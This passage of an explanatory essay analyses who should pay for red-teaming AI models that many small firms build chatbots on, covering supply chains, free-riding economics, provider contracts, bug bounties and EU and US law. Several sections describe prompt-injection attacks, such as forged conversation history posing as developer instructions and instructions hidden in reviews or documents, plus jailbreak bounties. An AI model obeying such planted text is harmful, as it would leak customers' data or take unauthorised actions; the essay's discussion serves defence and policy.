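# Who Pays for Red-Teaming the Many Small Users of Shared AI Models

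## Firms, tests and the economics of shared flaws

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find and fix its flaws. Armies and computer-security teams have long done it, and AI companies have more recently begun doing it to foundation models, the general AI models on which many different products run. Only a few companies train the leading models, but many thousands of other firms build customer chatbots and software agents on them. Most of these firms are too small to buy a serious adversarial test of what they run.

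Such testing could be paid for by the companies that train the models, the firms that offer chatbots to their customers, the firms that sit between the two, or a fund supported by many firms or taxpayers. The choice depends partly on fairness and law, but a good deal of it depends on who gains from a test and what happens when each party waits for another to pay.

### One chatbot and the firms behind it

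A travel agency with six employees might have a chat window on its website where customers ask about baggage rules or change the date of a booking. At least three other companies help provide that service. A model provider trains the foundation model and sells access to it through an API, which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive an answer. A plugin vendor sells the chat window and a dashboard where the agency types in its instructions and uploads its price list. A website platform such as WordPress or Shopify supplies the software that runs the site. The agency is the deployer, the firm that puts the application in front of customers, and the plugin vendor and the platform are intermediaries.

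Who pays whom along this chain varies. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* and found two payment arrangements. With some plugins, the website owner opens an account with the model provider and pays it directly. With the others, the plugin vendor holds that account and charges the website owner a periodic fee based on usage. An agency on the second plan may never deal with the model provider. In an April 2025 snapshot of the public web, 17,474 websites carried one of the 17 plugins, and 12,208 of them had a plugin of the second kind.

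These plugins serve what Kaya and colleagues call a "long tail" of deployers, the many small organizations that together make up a large share of deployments. Some of them seem to have little attention to spare for their chatbots. The researchers visited 200 of the sites and found a working chatbot on 125. On another 37, the chat window appeared but the chatbot did not work, and in 13 of those cases the owner had run out of OpenAI quota. A firm that lets its chatbot stop working for that reason is unlikely to commission a red team to test it.

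The top of the supply chain is much more concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the ties between AI organizations. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that concerned AI models, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 85 percent of those ties. The figure measures documented ties, not revenue, and the search started from 36 model providers, which biases the result toward them. Cen and colleagues expect revenue to be even more concentrated.

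The EU's AI Act divides the chain slightly differently. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, it distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. The plugin vendor would most likely count as a provider of AI systems. The website platform doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

### Shared flaws and local flaws

A shared flaw is a weakness in a model or component that every deployment built on it inherits. Because so many deployments rely on so few models and plugins, one flaw can affect thousands of them. Kaya and colleagues found that in eight of the 17 plugins, the visitor's browser sent the earlier conversation back with each new message, and the plugin never checked whether the visitor had changed it. An attacker could insert forged text, which in seven of the eight could even pass for the developer's own instructions. This is a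 form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. About 8,000 websites had the flaw through no fault of their owners. After the researchers reported it, the vendor of the most popular plugin fixed its code, which repaired the flaw for thousands of websites whose owners had paid nothing for the test and had probably never heard of it.

A local flaw is a weakness that one deployer creates through its own instructions, data, tools or permissions. Suppose the travel agency connects its chatbot to the booking system and lets it cancel any trip, when it should have access only to the trips of the customer in the chat. The florist may use the same model and plugin without having this problem. Testing the model alone would not reveal the flaw.

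Some faults depend on both the plugin and the site that uses it. Fifteen of the plugins could automatically read a website's text so that the chatbot would know the products, but they did not separate the owner's text from text posted by strangers. This is harmless on a site with no strangers' text, but on a shop with customer reviews, anyone can hide an instruction for the chatbot in a review. The researchers checked 100 online shops with one such plugin and found that 13 had chatbots that were already drawing on reviews.

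Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, extend this point with an example that involves no attack. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, the model writes a crisis response, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Each component did roughly what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh point out that each firm in such a chain can usually see and control only its own part, so testing one part at a time will miss faults of this sort. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) draws a legal conclusion from the same observation, that a rule placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. This is a reason to ask who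 should pay for each test, and to doubt that one answer will suit them all.

### Red team, scan and audit

The value of paying for red-teaming depends on what the money buys, and people use the term loosely. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed practitioners and observed three public events, and found that most exercises on generative AI follow four steps. The organizers assemble people who think critically, give them access to the system, let them try to draw bad behavior out of it, and analyze the results to fix the system and test later ones. At the travel agency, a tester might pose as a customer's husband, bury an instruction in a PDF itinerary, or ask for another traveler's passport number in Portuguese, choosing each attempt based on the chatbot's last answer.

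A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developer. NIST, the US standards agency, has a wider definition of *red team exercise* in its glossary, drawn from ordinary computer security. It describes a simulated attack on an organization's missions and business processes under realistic conditions. Such a red team might also phone the organization's staff and ask for a password. Singh and colleagues would like AI testing to recover some of this breadth, since typing prompts into a model doesn't test the organization around it.

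An automated scan is cheaper and shallower. The travel agency may already know such scans from taking card payments. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), a guide for merchants from the card industry's standards body, compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. A penetration test, in which a tester working mostly by hand tries to break in, is more like picking the lock. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, such testers mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a scan is a program that sends a fixed list of known attack prompts and counts how many succeed.

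Automation is blurring the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team found fully manual testing impractical once the company had so many AI products, and wrote an open-source tool to automate part of the work. A sensible buyer would ask whether the attack adapts to the target. A fixed list of attacks tried on the travel agency's chatbot will mostly test the underlying model, because the list's author knew nothing about the agency's bookings.

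A compliance audit compares a firm's claims and practices with a written standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which independent experts with deep access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. They worry that such audits could degenerate into a "checkbox exercise" and warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. An audit of the travel agency would be closer to the self-assessment questionnaire that card companies or banks ask merchants to complete. The agency could answer every question truthfully while its chatbot discloses passport numbers.

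*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that red-teaming has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria, and that some exercises may be more for show than for reducing risk. A rule that required somebody to pay for red-teaming without defining it could therefore reduce risk very little.

### The duty, the bill and the burden

Who must test, who gets the bill, and who ultimately bears the cost are separate questions, but arguments often confuse them. Card payments show how the party that must test can differ from the one that gets the bill. The PCI Security Standards Council advises merchants who use a hosting company to find out which of them is responsible for security scans, and to ask for documents showing that the host's scans include the merchant's site. The host may scan the site and recover the expense through its hosting fee. If the host's scans don't cover the site, the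 merchant has to arrange one.

Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up bearing a cost, regardless of who first receives the bill. Suppose a law requires a model provider to spend $400,000 a year on tests, and 4,000 deployers use the model. The provider might charge each deployer $100 more a year. The plugin vendor might pass that on in its fee, and the agency might then add a few cents to each booking, so travelers would pay. Or competition might hold prices down and leave the cost with the provider's shareholders.

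The side that can less easily walk away usually bears more of the cost. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that an application written around one model's peculiarities may be expensive to move to another. In the textbook chapter *Economics*, Ross Anderson illustrates this kind of lock-in with a company that pays $150 for office software for each of its 100 staff, or $15,000 in total, although a free alternative exists. The company will switch if doing so costs less than $15,000, and the seller will raise the price if it costs more. Similarly, a provider could pass its testing costs on to deployers who would find it expensive to leave.

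Competition, however, may make it hard for a provider to charge for voluntary testing that its rivals do not do. In the textbook competitive market, price settles at the cost of serving one more customer. That excludes the cost of testing the model, which is the same whether 400 agencies use it or 4,000. A rule that binds all providers removes this difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) states that there is no reason to think AI developers would refrain from passing costs on to consumers, but this is an expectation rather than a measurement.

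So the provider's owners may not bear the cost of a test billed to the provider, and the same is true of an agency billed as the deployer. Who gets the bill still matters a great deal, because it affects whether anyone orders the test.

### Why parties wait for each other

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Anderson's examples in *Economics* are a coal fire, which heats one house but sends smoke to the neighbors, and scientific research, which can benefit everyone once it is published. Anderson reports that economists think the world does only about a quarter of the research it should, because researchers capture so little of the benefit. Anderson traces many security failures to the same cause, since the people in charge of protecting a system often lose little when an attack succeeds, while others bear the loss. If the agency's chatbot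 leaks a passport number, the traveler suffers much of the harm. Other deployers get most of the benefit when the agency finds a flaw in the model and the provider repairs it.

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (2018) gives a small town's hurricane siren and open-source software as examples. Repairing a shared flaw fully fits the first half of the definition, since one deployer's use of a safer model takes nothing from the next. It fits the second half less well, because a provider could in principle sell a hardened version of its model at a higher price and leave everyone else with the weaker one. That would be awkward, since the provider would knowingly be serving a defective product to the customers who paid less. Open-weight models,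 which anyone can download, and published findings are much closer to pure public goods.

Free riding means relying on what others pay for instead of paying a share. In the economist Mancur Olson's classic 1965 account, as summarized in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a contribution is costly to the contributor and changes the total very little, so each person does better by holding back, although all would be better off if all paid. Taxation is the standard remedy. Model providers can also free ride on each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one careless developer could damage the whole industry, so each has a motive to spend less on safety and let its competitors share the consequences.

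### Varian's three cases

How bad free riding gets depends on how individual efforts combine. In 2003, Hal Varian, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed this for computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, building on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer. He uses the example of a walled city, whose defense may depend on the total work that all the builders put into one wall, on the wall's lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, on the highest one.

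In the model, each party i puts in an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P, which rises with the combined effort F, though each extra unit helps less than the one before. With two parties, the first chooses its effort to maximize

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · v₁ − c₁x₁

and the second does likewise. Everything then turns on F.

In the **total effort** case (F = x₁ + x₂), each party would stop adding effort when the next unit costs it more than it gains. The party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost has the higher stopping point. It supplies all the effort, because by the time it stops, the other has no reason to add any. The result is always too little effort, since that party counts its own benefit (v₁) but not the other's (v₂). The effort can also come from the wrong party, because the one that cares most is not necessarily the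 one that can do the job at the lowest cost. Varian shows that as the number of identical parties grows, the total effort they provide stays the same while the ideal amount rises, so the shortfall grows.

In the **weakest-link** case, F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so nobody gains by making more effort than the party making the least. Everyone matches the level that suits the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. They may settle even lower, because if one party does nothing, the other's best response is to do nothing too. When costs differ, each new party may be a weaker link than the existing ones, so systems become less reliable as they grow. If all the parties are identical, they can reach the ideal level without outside help.

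In the **best single effort** case, F is the larger of x₁ and x₂. Again, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays while the rest free-ride, and it stops when further effort would no longer benefit it.

The remedies also differ. Under total effort, the fine should equal the harm that a failure does to others and fall on the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost. This kind of strict liability does not work in general under the weakest link, where a court has to set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall short of it. If one party moves first under total effort, it may be able to do nothing and leave the work to the other, so reliability is no higher than when both choose at once. Researchers now study this in formal models of AI supply chains, with a provider and a deployer as the two parties.

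The total-effort case fits shared flaws best, and Anderson's chapter also puts vulnerability testing in that category. An hour of good testing on a model can uncover a flaw for everyone who uses it, whether a provider, a travel agency or a university pays for the hour. Where tests overlap, the best-single-effort case fits better. If ten deployers run the same off-the-shelf list of attacks on the same model, nine of them learn nothing new. In both cases the economics predicts one payer and many free riders, and the payer will almost certainly be the provider. It has the most revenue at stake and the cheapest access to its own model, and it can repair the flaw. An agency that found a flaw in the model could only report it and hope the provider fixed it.

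Attackers make shared flaws worse. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, extend Varian's analysis to many players and note that when everyone runs similar software, the writers of malicious code can repeat an attack cheaply. In a version of Varian's model with an attacker, the defender can keep the attacker away with modest effort if the defender's cost is lower relative to the stakes than the attacker's. If the attacker has the better ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. A prompt that works on 4,000 chatbots is worth far more to a criminal than one that works only on a single travel agency's chatbot.

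Local flaws seem closer to a weakest-link problem, at least within one deployment. The agency's chatbot is about as safe as the worst of its instructions, data sources and permissions. Thorough testing of the model does not make up for giving the chatbot permission to cancel any trip in the system. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a single weak password that lets an attacker into a whole organization.

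Deployments of a shared model often have no link to one another. A travel agency's careless permissions do not expose a florist, though they might expose other travel agencies if all of them share one booking system. Where there is no such link and outsiders are not harmed, a test for local flaws is a private purchase, like a lock for the front door, and the theory of public goods does not apply.

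### An invented example with 4,000 deployers

These numbers are invented, and real test prices vary widely. Suppose 4,000 small deployers use the same model. Its shared flaws cost them $12 million a year in expected losses (the sum of each possible loss times its probability), or $3,000 per deployer. Each test campaign costs $200,000, including fixing the flaws it finds, and halves the remaining expected loss.

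| Campaign | Loss it prevents for all 4,000 | Provider's 10% of that | One deployer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000,000 | $600,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $3,000,000 | $300,000 | $750 |
| 3 | $1,500,000 | $150,000 | $375 |
| 4 | $750,000 | $75,000 | $188 |
| 5 | $375,000 | $37,500 | $94 |
| 6 | $187,500 | $18,750 | $47 |

For the deployers as a group, a campaign is worth buying if it prevents more than $200,000 of losses. The first five campaigns do, and the sixth falls just short. Together, the first five cost $1 million and cut the expected loss from $12 million to $375,000.

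Suppose the provider captures 10 percent of the benefit, through customers who stay and the prices they are willing to pay. The second campaign is then worth $300,000 to it and the third only $150,000. Each campaign costs $200,000, so the provider buys two. A lone deployer would save only $1,500 from a campaign, so it buys none. It would buy none even if the provider had bought none.

After two campaigns, $3 million of expected losses remain. The three missing campaigns would have cost $600,000 and prevented $2.625 million of those losses. So the group gives up a net gain of about $2 million a year, although no member has been negligent, judged by its own accounts.

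The provider would have to capture a little over 13 percent to buy the third campaign, about 27 percent to buy the fourth, and more than 53 percent to buy the fifth. A provider can therefore take its customers' losses fairly seriously and still stop early. Lock-in may make this worse, because the provider loses less revenue after a bad incident when customers cannot easily leave.

The deployers could also organize. If all 4,000 joined a pooled fund to buy the three missing campaigns, each would pay $150 and save about $656. But a deployer that keeps its $150 gets the same repaired model as long as the others pay. A small group could not fund all three from its own savings, because the fifth campaign saves each member $94 and takes 2,134 members to cover its cost. A provider that expected the fund to buy all five campaigns might well cancel its own two.

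Real campaigns do not reliably halve the remaining risk, as they do in this example. A new version of the model can also bring new flaws, so the group would have to keep buying campaigns. The $12 million excludes losses to the deployers' customers. If customers lost seven cents for every dollar that deployers lost, the sixth campaign would also be worth its price.

### When an untested chatbot is no failure

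The calculation is different for local flaws. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test of the travel agency's own instructions, data and permissions costs $10,000 and would save the agency $1,500 in expected losses. The agency declines, rightly if nobody else stands to lose anything. If all 4,000 deployers bought such a test, they would spend $40 million to save $6 million. Because each deployer has different instructions and permissions, each must pay full price for its own test, whereas a campaign on the shared model costs the same however many firms rely on it.

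Now suppose that the same test would also spare the agency's customers $12,000 in expected losses from leaked passports and wrongly canceled trips. The total benefit is $13,500, which is more than the test costs, but the agency still declines because it receives only $1,500 of that benefit. This is a market failure, because the agency and its customers together would be better off with the test, yet nobody buys it. In this example, the market fails when the test would prevent more than $8,500 in expected harm to customers. A chatbot that recites opening hours is surely below that threshold, while one that holds passport scans may be far above it.

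Showing that the market has failed therefore requires evidence of harm to outsiders, not just an untested deployment. That harm is the figure the agency has least reason to estimate.

If the agency had to compensate its customers in full, it would bear the whole $13,500 and would buy the test. Customers could in principle also encourage testing by paying slightly more to book with an agency that tests its chatbot, but they cannot tell a tested chatbot from an untested one. Anderson counts security among the markets for "lemons", where buyers who cannot judge quality will not pay extra for it.

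The agency has a cheaper option than either. Grossklags and colleagues distinguish protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller, as a backup does. Self-insurance benefits the firm that buys it whatever anyone else does, so the agency doesn't have to wait for others to act. If the chatbot has no access to passport scans and has to hand every cancellation to a human, the agency avoids most of the $13,500 loss even before any testing.

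## Who pays today under contracts and law

The travel agency in the last example turned down a $10,000 test because it would mostly have protected the agency's customers. A contract or law could change that decision by making someone compensate those customers or by requiring the test. Today's contracts and laws do little of either for an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Model providers leave most of the risk with the firms that build on their models, and the one law that expressly requires adversarial testing of foundation models covers only the most capable ones.

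### What the providers promise

Suppose the agency opens its own account with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and spends $40 a month. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agency gets the service "as is", with no warranty that the answers will be accurate. The agency must judge whether the answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them first. It must also tell its customers to check factual statements before relying on them.

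If the service causes a loss, neither side owes the other more than the previous 12 months' fees, which come to $480 for the agency. Neither can claim for lost profits, business or data. These limits also apply to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law permits.

The cap depends on what a customer spends, which may have little to do with the harm a flaw can cause. If each of the 4,000 deployers in the earlier invented example spent $40 a month and recovered the full $480, the provider would pay $1.92 million, while the deployers' expected losses from shared flaws were $12 million a year. A provider also has future sales to protect, but its contracts alone give it only a weak reason to keep testing.

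Providers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses when a third party sues. Anthropic's covers claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. It would help if someone sued the agency over text the chatbot had copied from a guidebook, but not if a traveler sued over a leaked passport number. In return, the customer must defend Anthropic against claims about the customer's data or about uses that break Anthropic's rules. The 12-month cap does not limit either promise.

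OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025 placed broader obligations on customers. OpenAI warranted that its services would materially match their documentation, which is more than Anthropic offers. But customers had to indemnify OpenAI against any claim related to the applications they built, again with no cap. If a traveler sued OpenAI over something the agency's chatbot did, the agency could end up paying OpenAI's lawyers. A later version, dated January 1, 2026, keeps the 12-month limit on ordinary liability, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in such contracts.

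OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, extend its indemnity to the model's outputs, but only for intellectual property. A customer loses this protection if it disabled, ignored or failed to use a relevant safety feature. Customers who use OpenAI's own agents are responsible for what those agents do, including their purchases. Google Cloud also lists services sold with an added indemnity, including its Gemini models when customers use them through its Vertex AI platform.

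Most of the websites in the plugin study by Kaya and colleagues would not have even the $480 claim, because the plugin vendor was the model provider's customer. A travel agency in that position has to rely on whatever the vendor promises. Its insurance may not cover its losses, since some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI.

### Whether a deployer may attack its own chatbot

The terms require evaluating outputs, which is a much lighter task than red-teaming. The contract might restrict an agency that wanted to do more.

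The part of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* about breaking into computers allows security testing on systems that the tester owns or operates. A separate part, about abuse of Anthropic's platform, bans attempts to bypass the guardrails in Anthropic's products without its prior authorization, such as by prompt injection or jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, this version took effect on November 12, 2026.

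A tester is probably allowed to ask the agency's chatbot for another customer's booking, because the test concerns permissions that the agency set. It is less clear that a tester may hide a hostile instruction in a PDF itinerary, because that is a prompt injection, which the policy names. But this is the attack that an agency with a document-reading chatbot most needs to try.

The 2025 OpenAI agreement barred customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and OpenAI's undated version for US government buyers has the same ban. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer that broke this rule lost its protection against claims for indirect losses. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* likewise barred developers from attempting to bypass its safety features.

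A provider seems unlikely to punish a small customer for carefully testing its own chatbot, but it could suspend the account, which would take the chatbot offline. A company that wanted to sell cheap tests to hundreds of travel agencies would have more to lose and would want written permission. Providers could easily grant a standing permission for such tests, although this would make it somewhat harder to tell attackers from testers.

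### What the providers already fund

Model providers pay for a good deal of testing. Anthropic runs safety evaluations, risk assessments and bias evaluations on each model before release, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. OpenAI and Microsoft also have internal red teams. The travel agency benefits from this work for free whenever it leads to a safer model.

Providers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, but these mostly exclude the flaws that a small deployer would worry about. Anthropic's public bounty policy, published in May 2026, covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though Anthropic invites people to report them by email. If a report leads to another company fixing a flaw, with Anthropic coordinating, the finder may get $100.

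Anthropic pays far more for one kind of jailbreak. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts and draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Testers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they get free access to a model for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get five biology questions answered with one prompt. Model providers have good reason to worry about biological weapons, but a travel agency's customers gain little from this testing beyond what everyone gains.

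*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the program closest to the agency's problem. The program rewards reports of attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. But the program covers OpenAI's own products, such as its browser and ChatGPT Agent. The same attack on a chatbot the agency built with OpenAI's model would not obviously qualify, even if it exploited the same weakness.

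Google draws a similar line. Its AI bounty, relaunched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, though some injections do qualify. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives examples, including one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. By the time of the relaunch, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, a small sum for a company of its size.

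Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty program. Jailbreaks typically affect only the session of the user who wrote them, and Google found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters if only the first reporter gets paid. The first reason is weaker for a deployer like the agency, because a customer who jailbreaks its chatbot does so in a session connected to the agency's booking system.

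In late 2026 the two largest American AI startups also let in outside assessors. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR had received access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

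These assessors concentrate on what the most advanced models might do. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It plans to study autonomous capabilities, track whether AI is improving itself, evaluate monitoring systems and investigate incidents, among other projects. Some of this work may help small deployers, since a model that ignores restrictions in a laboratory could also ignore them in a booking system. But none of it involves reviewing the travel agency's instructions or permissions.

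So provider-funded testing helps a small deployment when the flaw is in the model and is a kind the provider already cares about, but much less when the flaw is in a plugin. Kaya and colleagues found the forged-message flaw in the plugins without any provider's bounty program.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to settling who must test a foundation model. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the leading models exceed. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

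The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine gives providers a much stronger incentive than a contractual cap of $480.

However, the Act requires this testing to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance focuses on four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider could test thoroughly for all four and still learn little about whether a customer can persuade a chatbot to cancel someone else's trip.

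Article 53 also requires providers to explain a model's capabilities and limitations to firms that build AI systems on it, well enough for those firms to meet their own legal duties. Here that firm would be the plugin vendor. The travel agency, as a deployer, has no right to this information. An annex lists what providers must include, such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and the technical means of integrating it, but it doesn't list the results of adversarial tests. A description of that testing goes into a separate file, which the EU's AI Office can request.

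The agency has few duties of its own while its chatbot answers questions about baggage. Article 50 requires the provider of the chatbot system, again most likely the plugin vendor, to design it so that the agency's customers know they are dealing with AI. Anthropic's usage policy imposes the same duty on Anthropic's own customers by contract.

Much heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The provider of such a system must test it and make it resistant to attack, including by inputs designed to make the model err. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs, but does not have to commission a red team. A deployer can become the legal provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or puts an ordinary system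 to a high-risk use. For example, a six-person agency that used its booking chatbot to rank job applicants could take on all of a provider's duties.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules. A firm with a high-risk system can check the Act's current text for the date that binds it. The proposal did not delay the testing duty for the most capable models.

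Small firms get some relief but no general exemption. They can use simplified technical documents, have priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out a system) and pay lower fees for official assessments. Their maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a large firm's is the higher of the two. If the agency turned over €1 million a year and broke a rule with a limit of €15 million or 3 percent, it could owe at most €30,000. The lower limit helps a small firm survive a mistake but provides no money for testing.

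Two EU laws that are not specifically about AI come closer to requiring tests of what small firms run. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires anyone who handles personal data to secure it in proportion to the risk and, where appropriate, to have a process for regularly testing the security measures. A travel agency that gives its chatbot access to passport scans handles personal data, and a traveler harmed by a breach of the rules can claim compensation. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software products to test their security regularly. It should cover many commercial plugins, though its treatment of open-source software is more complicated.

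### Product liability from December 9, 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, without the victim having to prove negligence, but it does not require anyone to test. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was long disputed.

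The new directive settles that dispute by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or over the internet. It also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable. The plugin vendor would therefore be liable for a defective chatbot, and the model provider would probably be liable too if its model caused the defect. The victim can claim the whole loss from either. The agency would normally not count as a manufacturer because it only uses the chatbot to serve customers.

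Several of the directive's rules should encourage testing. A company cannot use its contract terms to escape liability to an injured person, so the "as is" clause and the 12-month cap would not protect it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A manufacturer remains responsible when it fails to supply a security update that was within its control. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity.

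The directive may matter very little to the travel agency's customers, though. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal-use data, but not purely financial losses or privacy violations on their own. A chatbot's dangerous answer about medication might lead to a claim, but a leaked passport number or a canceled holiday usually would not. These harms made up most of the $13,500 in the earlier example, and the traveler would have to claim for them under data-protection or contract law, usually against the agency.

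If a small software firm makes a component for a larger manufacturer's product, the two can agree that the manufacturer will not recover compensation from the small firm. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

### The American states

The United States has no general federal requirement for AI companies to test their models, and state laws vary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and whether they use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on similarly large developers. Neither law applies to the travel agency or its plugin vendor, and both concern disasters that kill or injure many people or cause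 enormous damage.

Texas law comes closer to covering ordinary deployments. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in effect since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. The act does not require tests, but it rewards firms that pay for them. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered its own violation through testing, including red-team testing, which the act mentions specifically. The reward is small for the travel agency, because most of the bans require intent and so usually wouldn't apply to an agency that was only careless with its chatbot.

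Colorado went further in 2024 with an act that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the yearly impact assessments and formal risk program if they did not train the system on their own data, but they still owed reasonable care. Lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026 while they debated a narrower replacement, so Colorado deployers need to check which version now applies. Illinois, by contrast, bans discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions even by employers with only one employee.

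Ordinary liability law still applies everywhere. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in a California court by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and Utah has a similar rule for violations of its consumer-protection law. A traveler misled by the agency's chatbot can therefore still sue the agency. This gives the agency some reason to test, but only if travelers notice the harm, can trace it to the chatbot, and lose enough to make a claim worthwhile.

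### Duties and spending, layer by layer

The table covers an ordinary chatbot except where it mentions high-risk uses. "Unknown" marks a gap in public information. For example, the providers' terms and bounty rules give the size of individual rewards but not a total testing budget.

| Layer | Legal duty | Contractual duty | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | EU: adversarial testing of the most capable models for systemic risks, and information for firms that build on any general-purpose model. California, and New York from 2027: published safety plans from the largest developers | Intellectual-property indemnity; other liability mostly limited to 12 months' fees | Internal tests, bounties of up to $35,000 per jailbreak, and access for outside assessors. Total unknown |
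| Plugin vendor | EU: disclosure that the customer is talking to AI; testing of high-risk systems, with a disputed start date; regular security tests of many software products from December 2027. US: few duties specific to AI | To the provider: follow usage rules and evaluate outputs. To the deployer: varies, largely unknown | Unknown |
| Website platform | No clear role in the AI Act; possible duties for the software it sells | Unknown | Unknown |
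| Deployer | EU: secure personal data, with regular testing where appropriate; oversight and monitoring for high-risk uses. US: ordinary liability, and anti-discrimination rules in some states | Evaluate outputs, supervise agents and, with some providers, cover claims over its own application | Unknown, probably close to nothing for most small firms |
| Outside assessors | No general duty to test | Access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | METR: about $71 million in commitments over six months, for all its work. Share that helps small deployers unknown |

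## The case that model providers should pay

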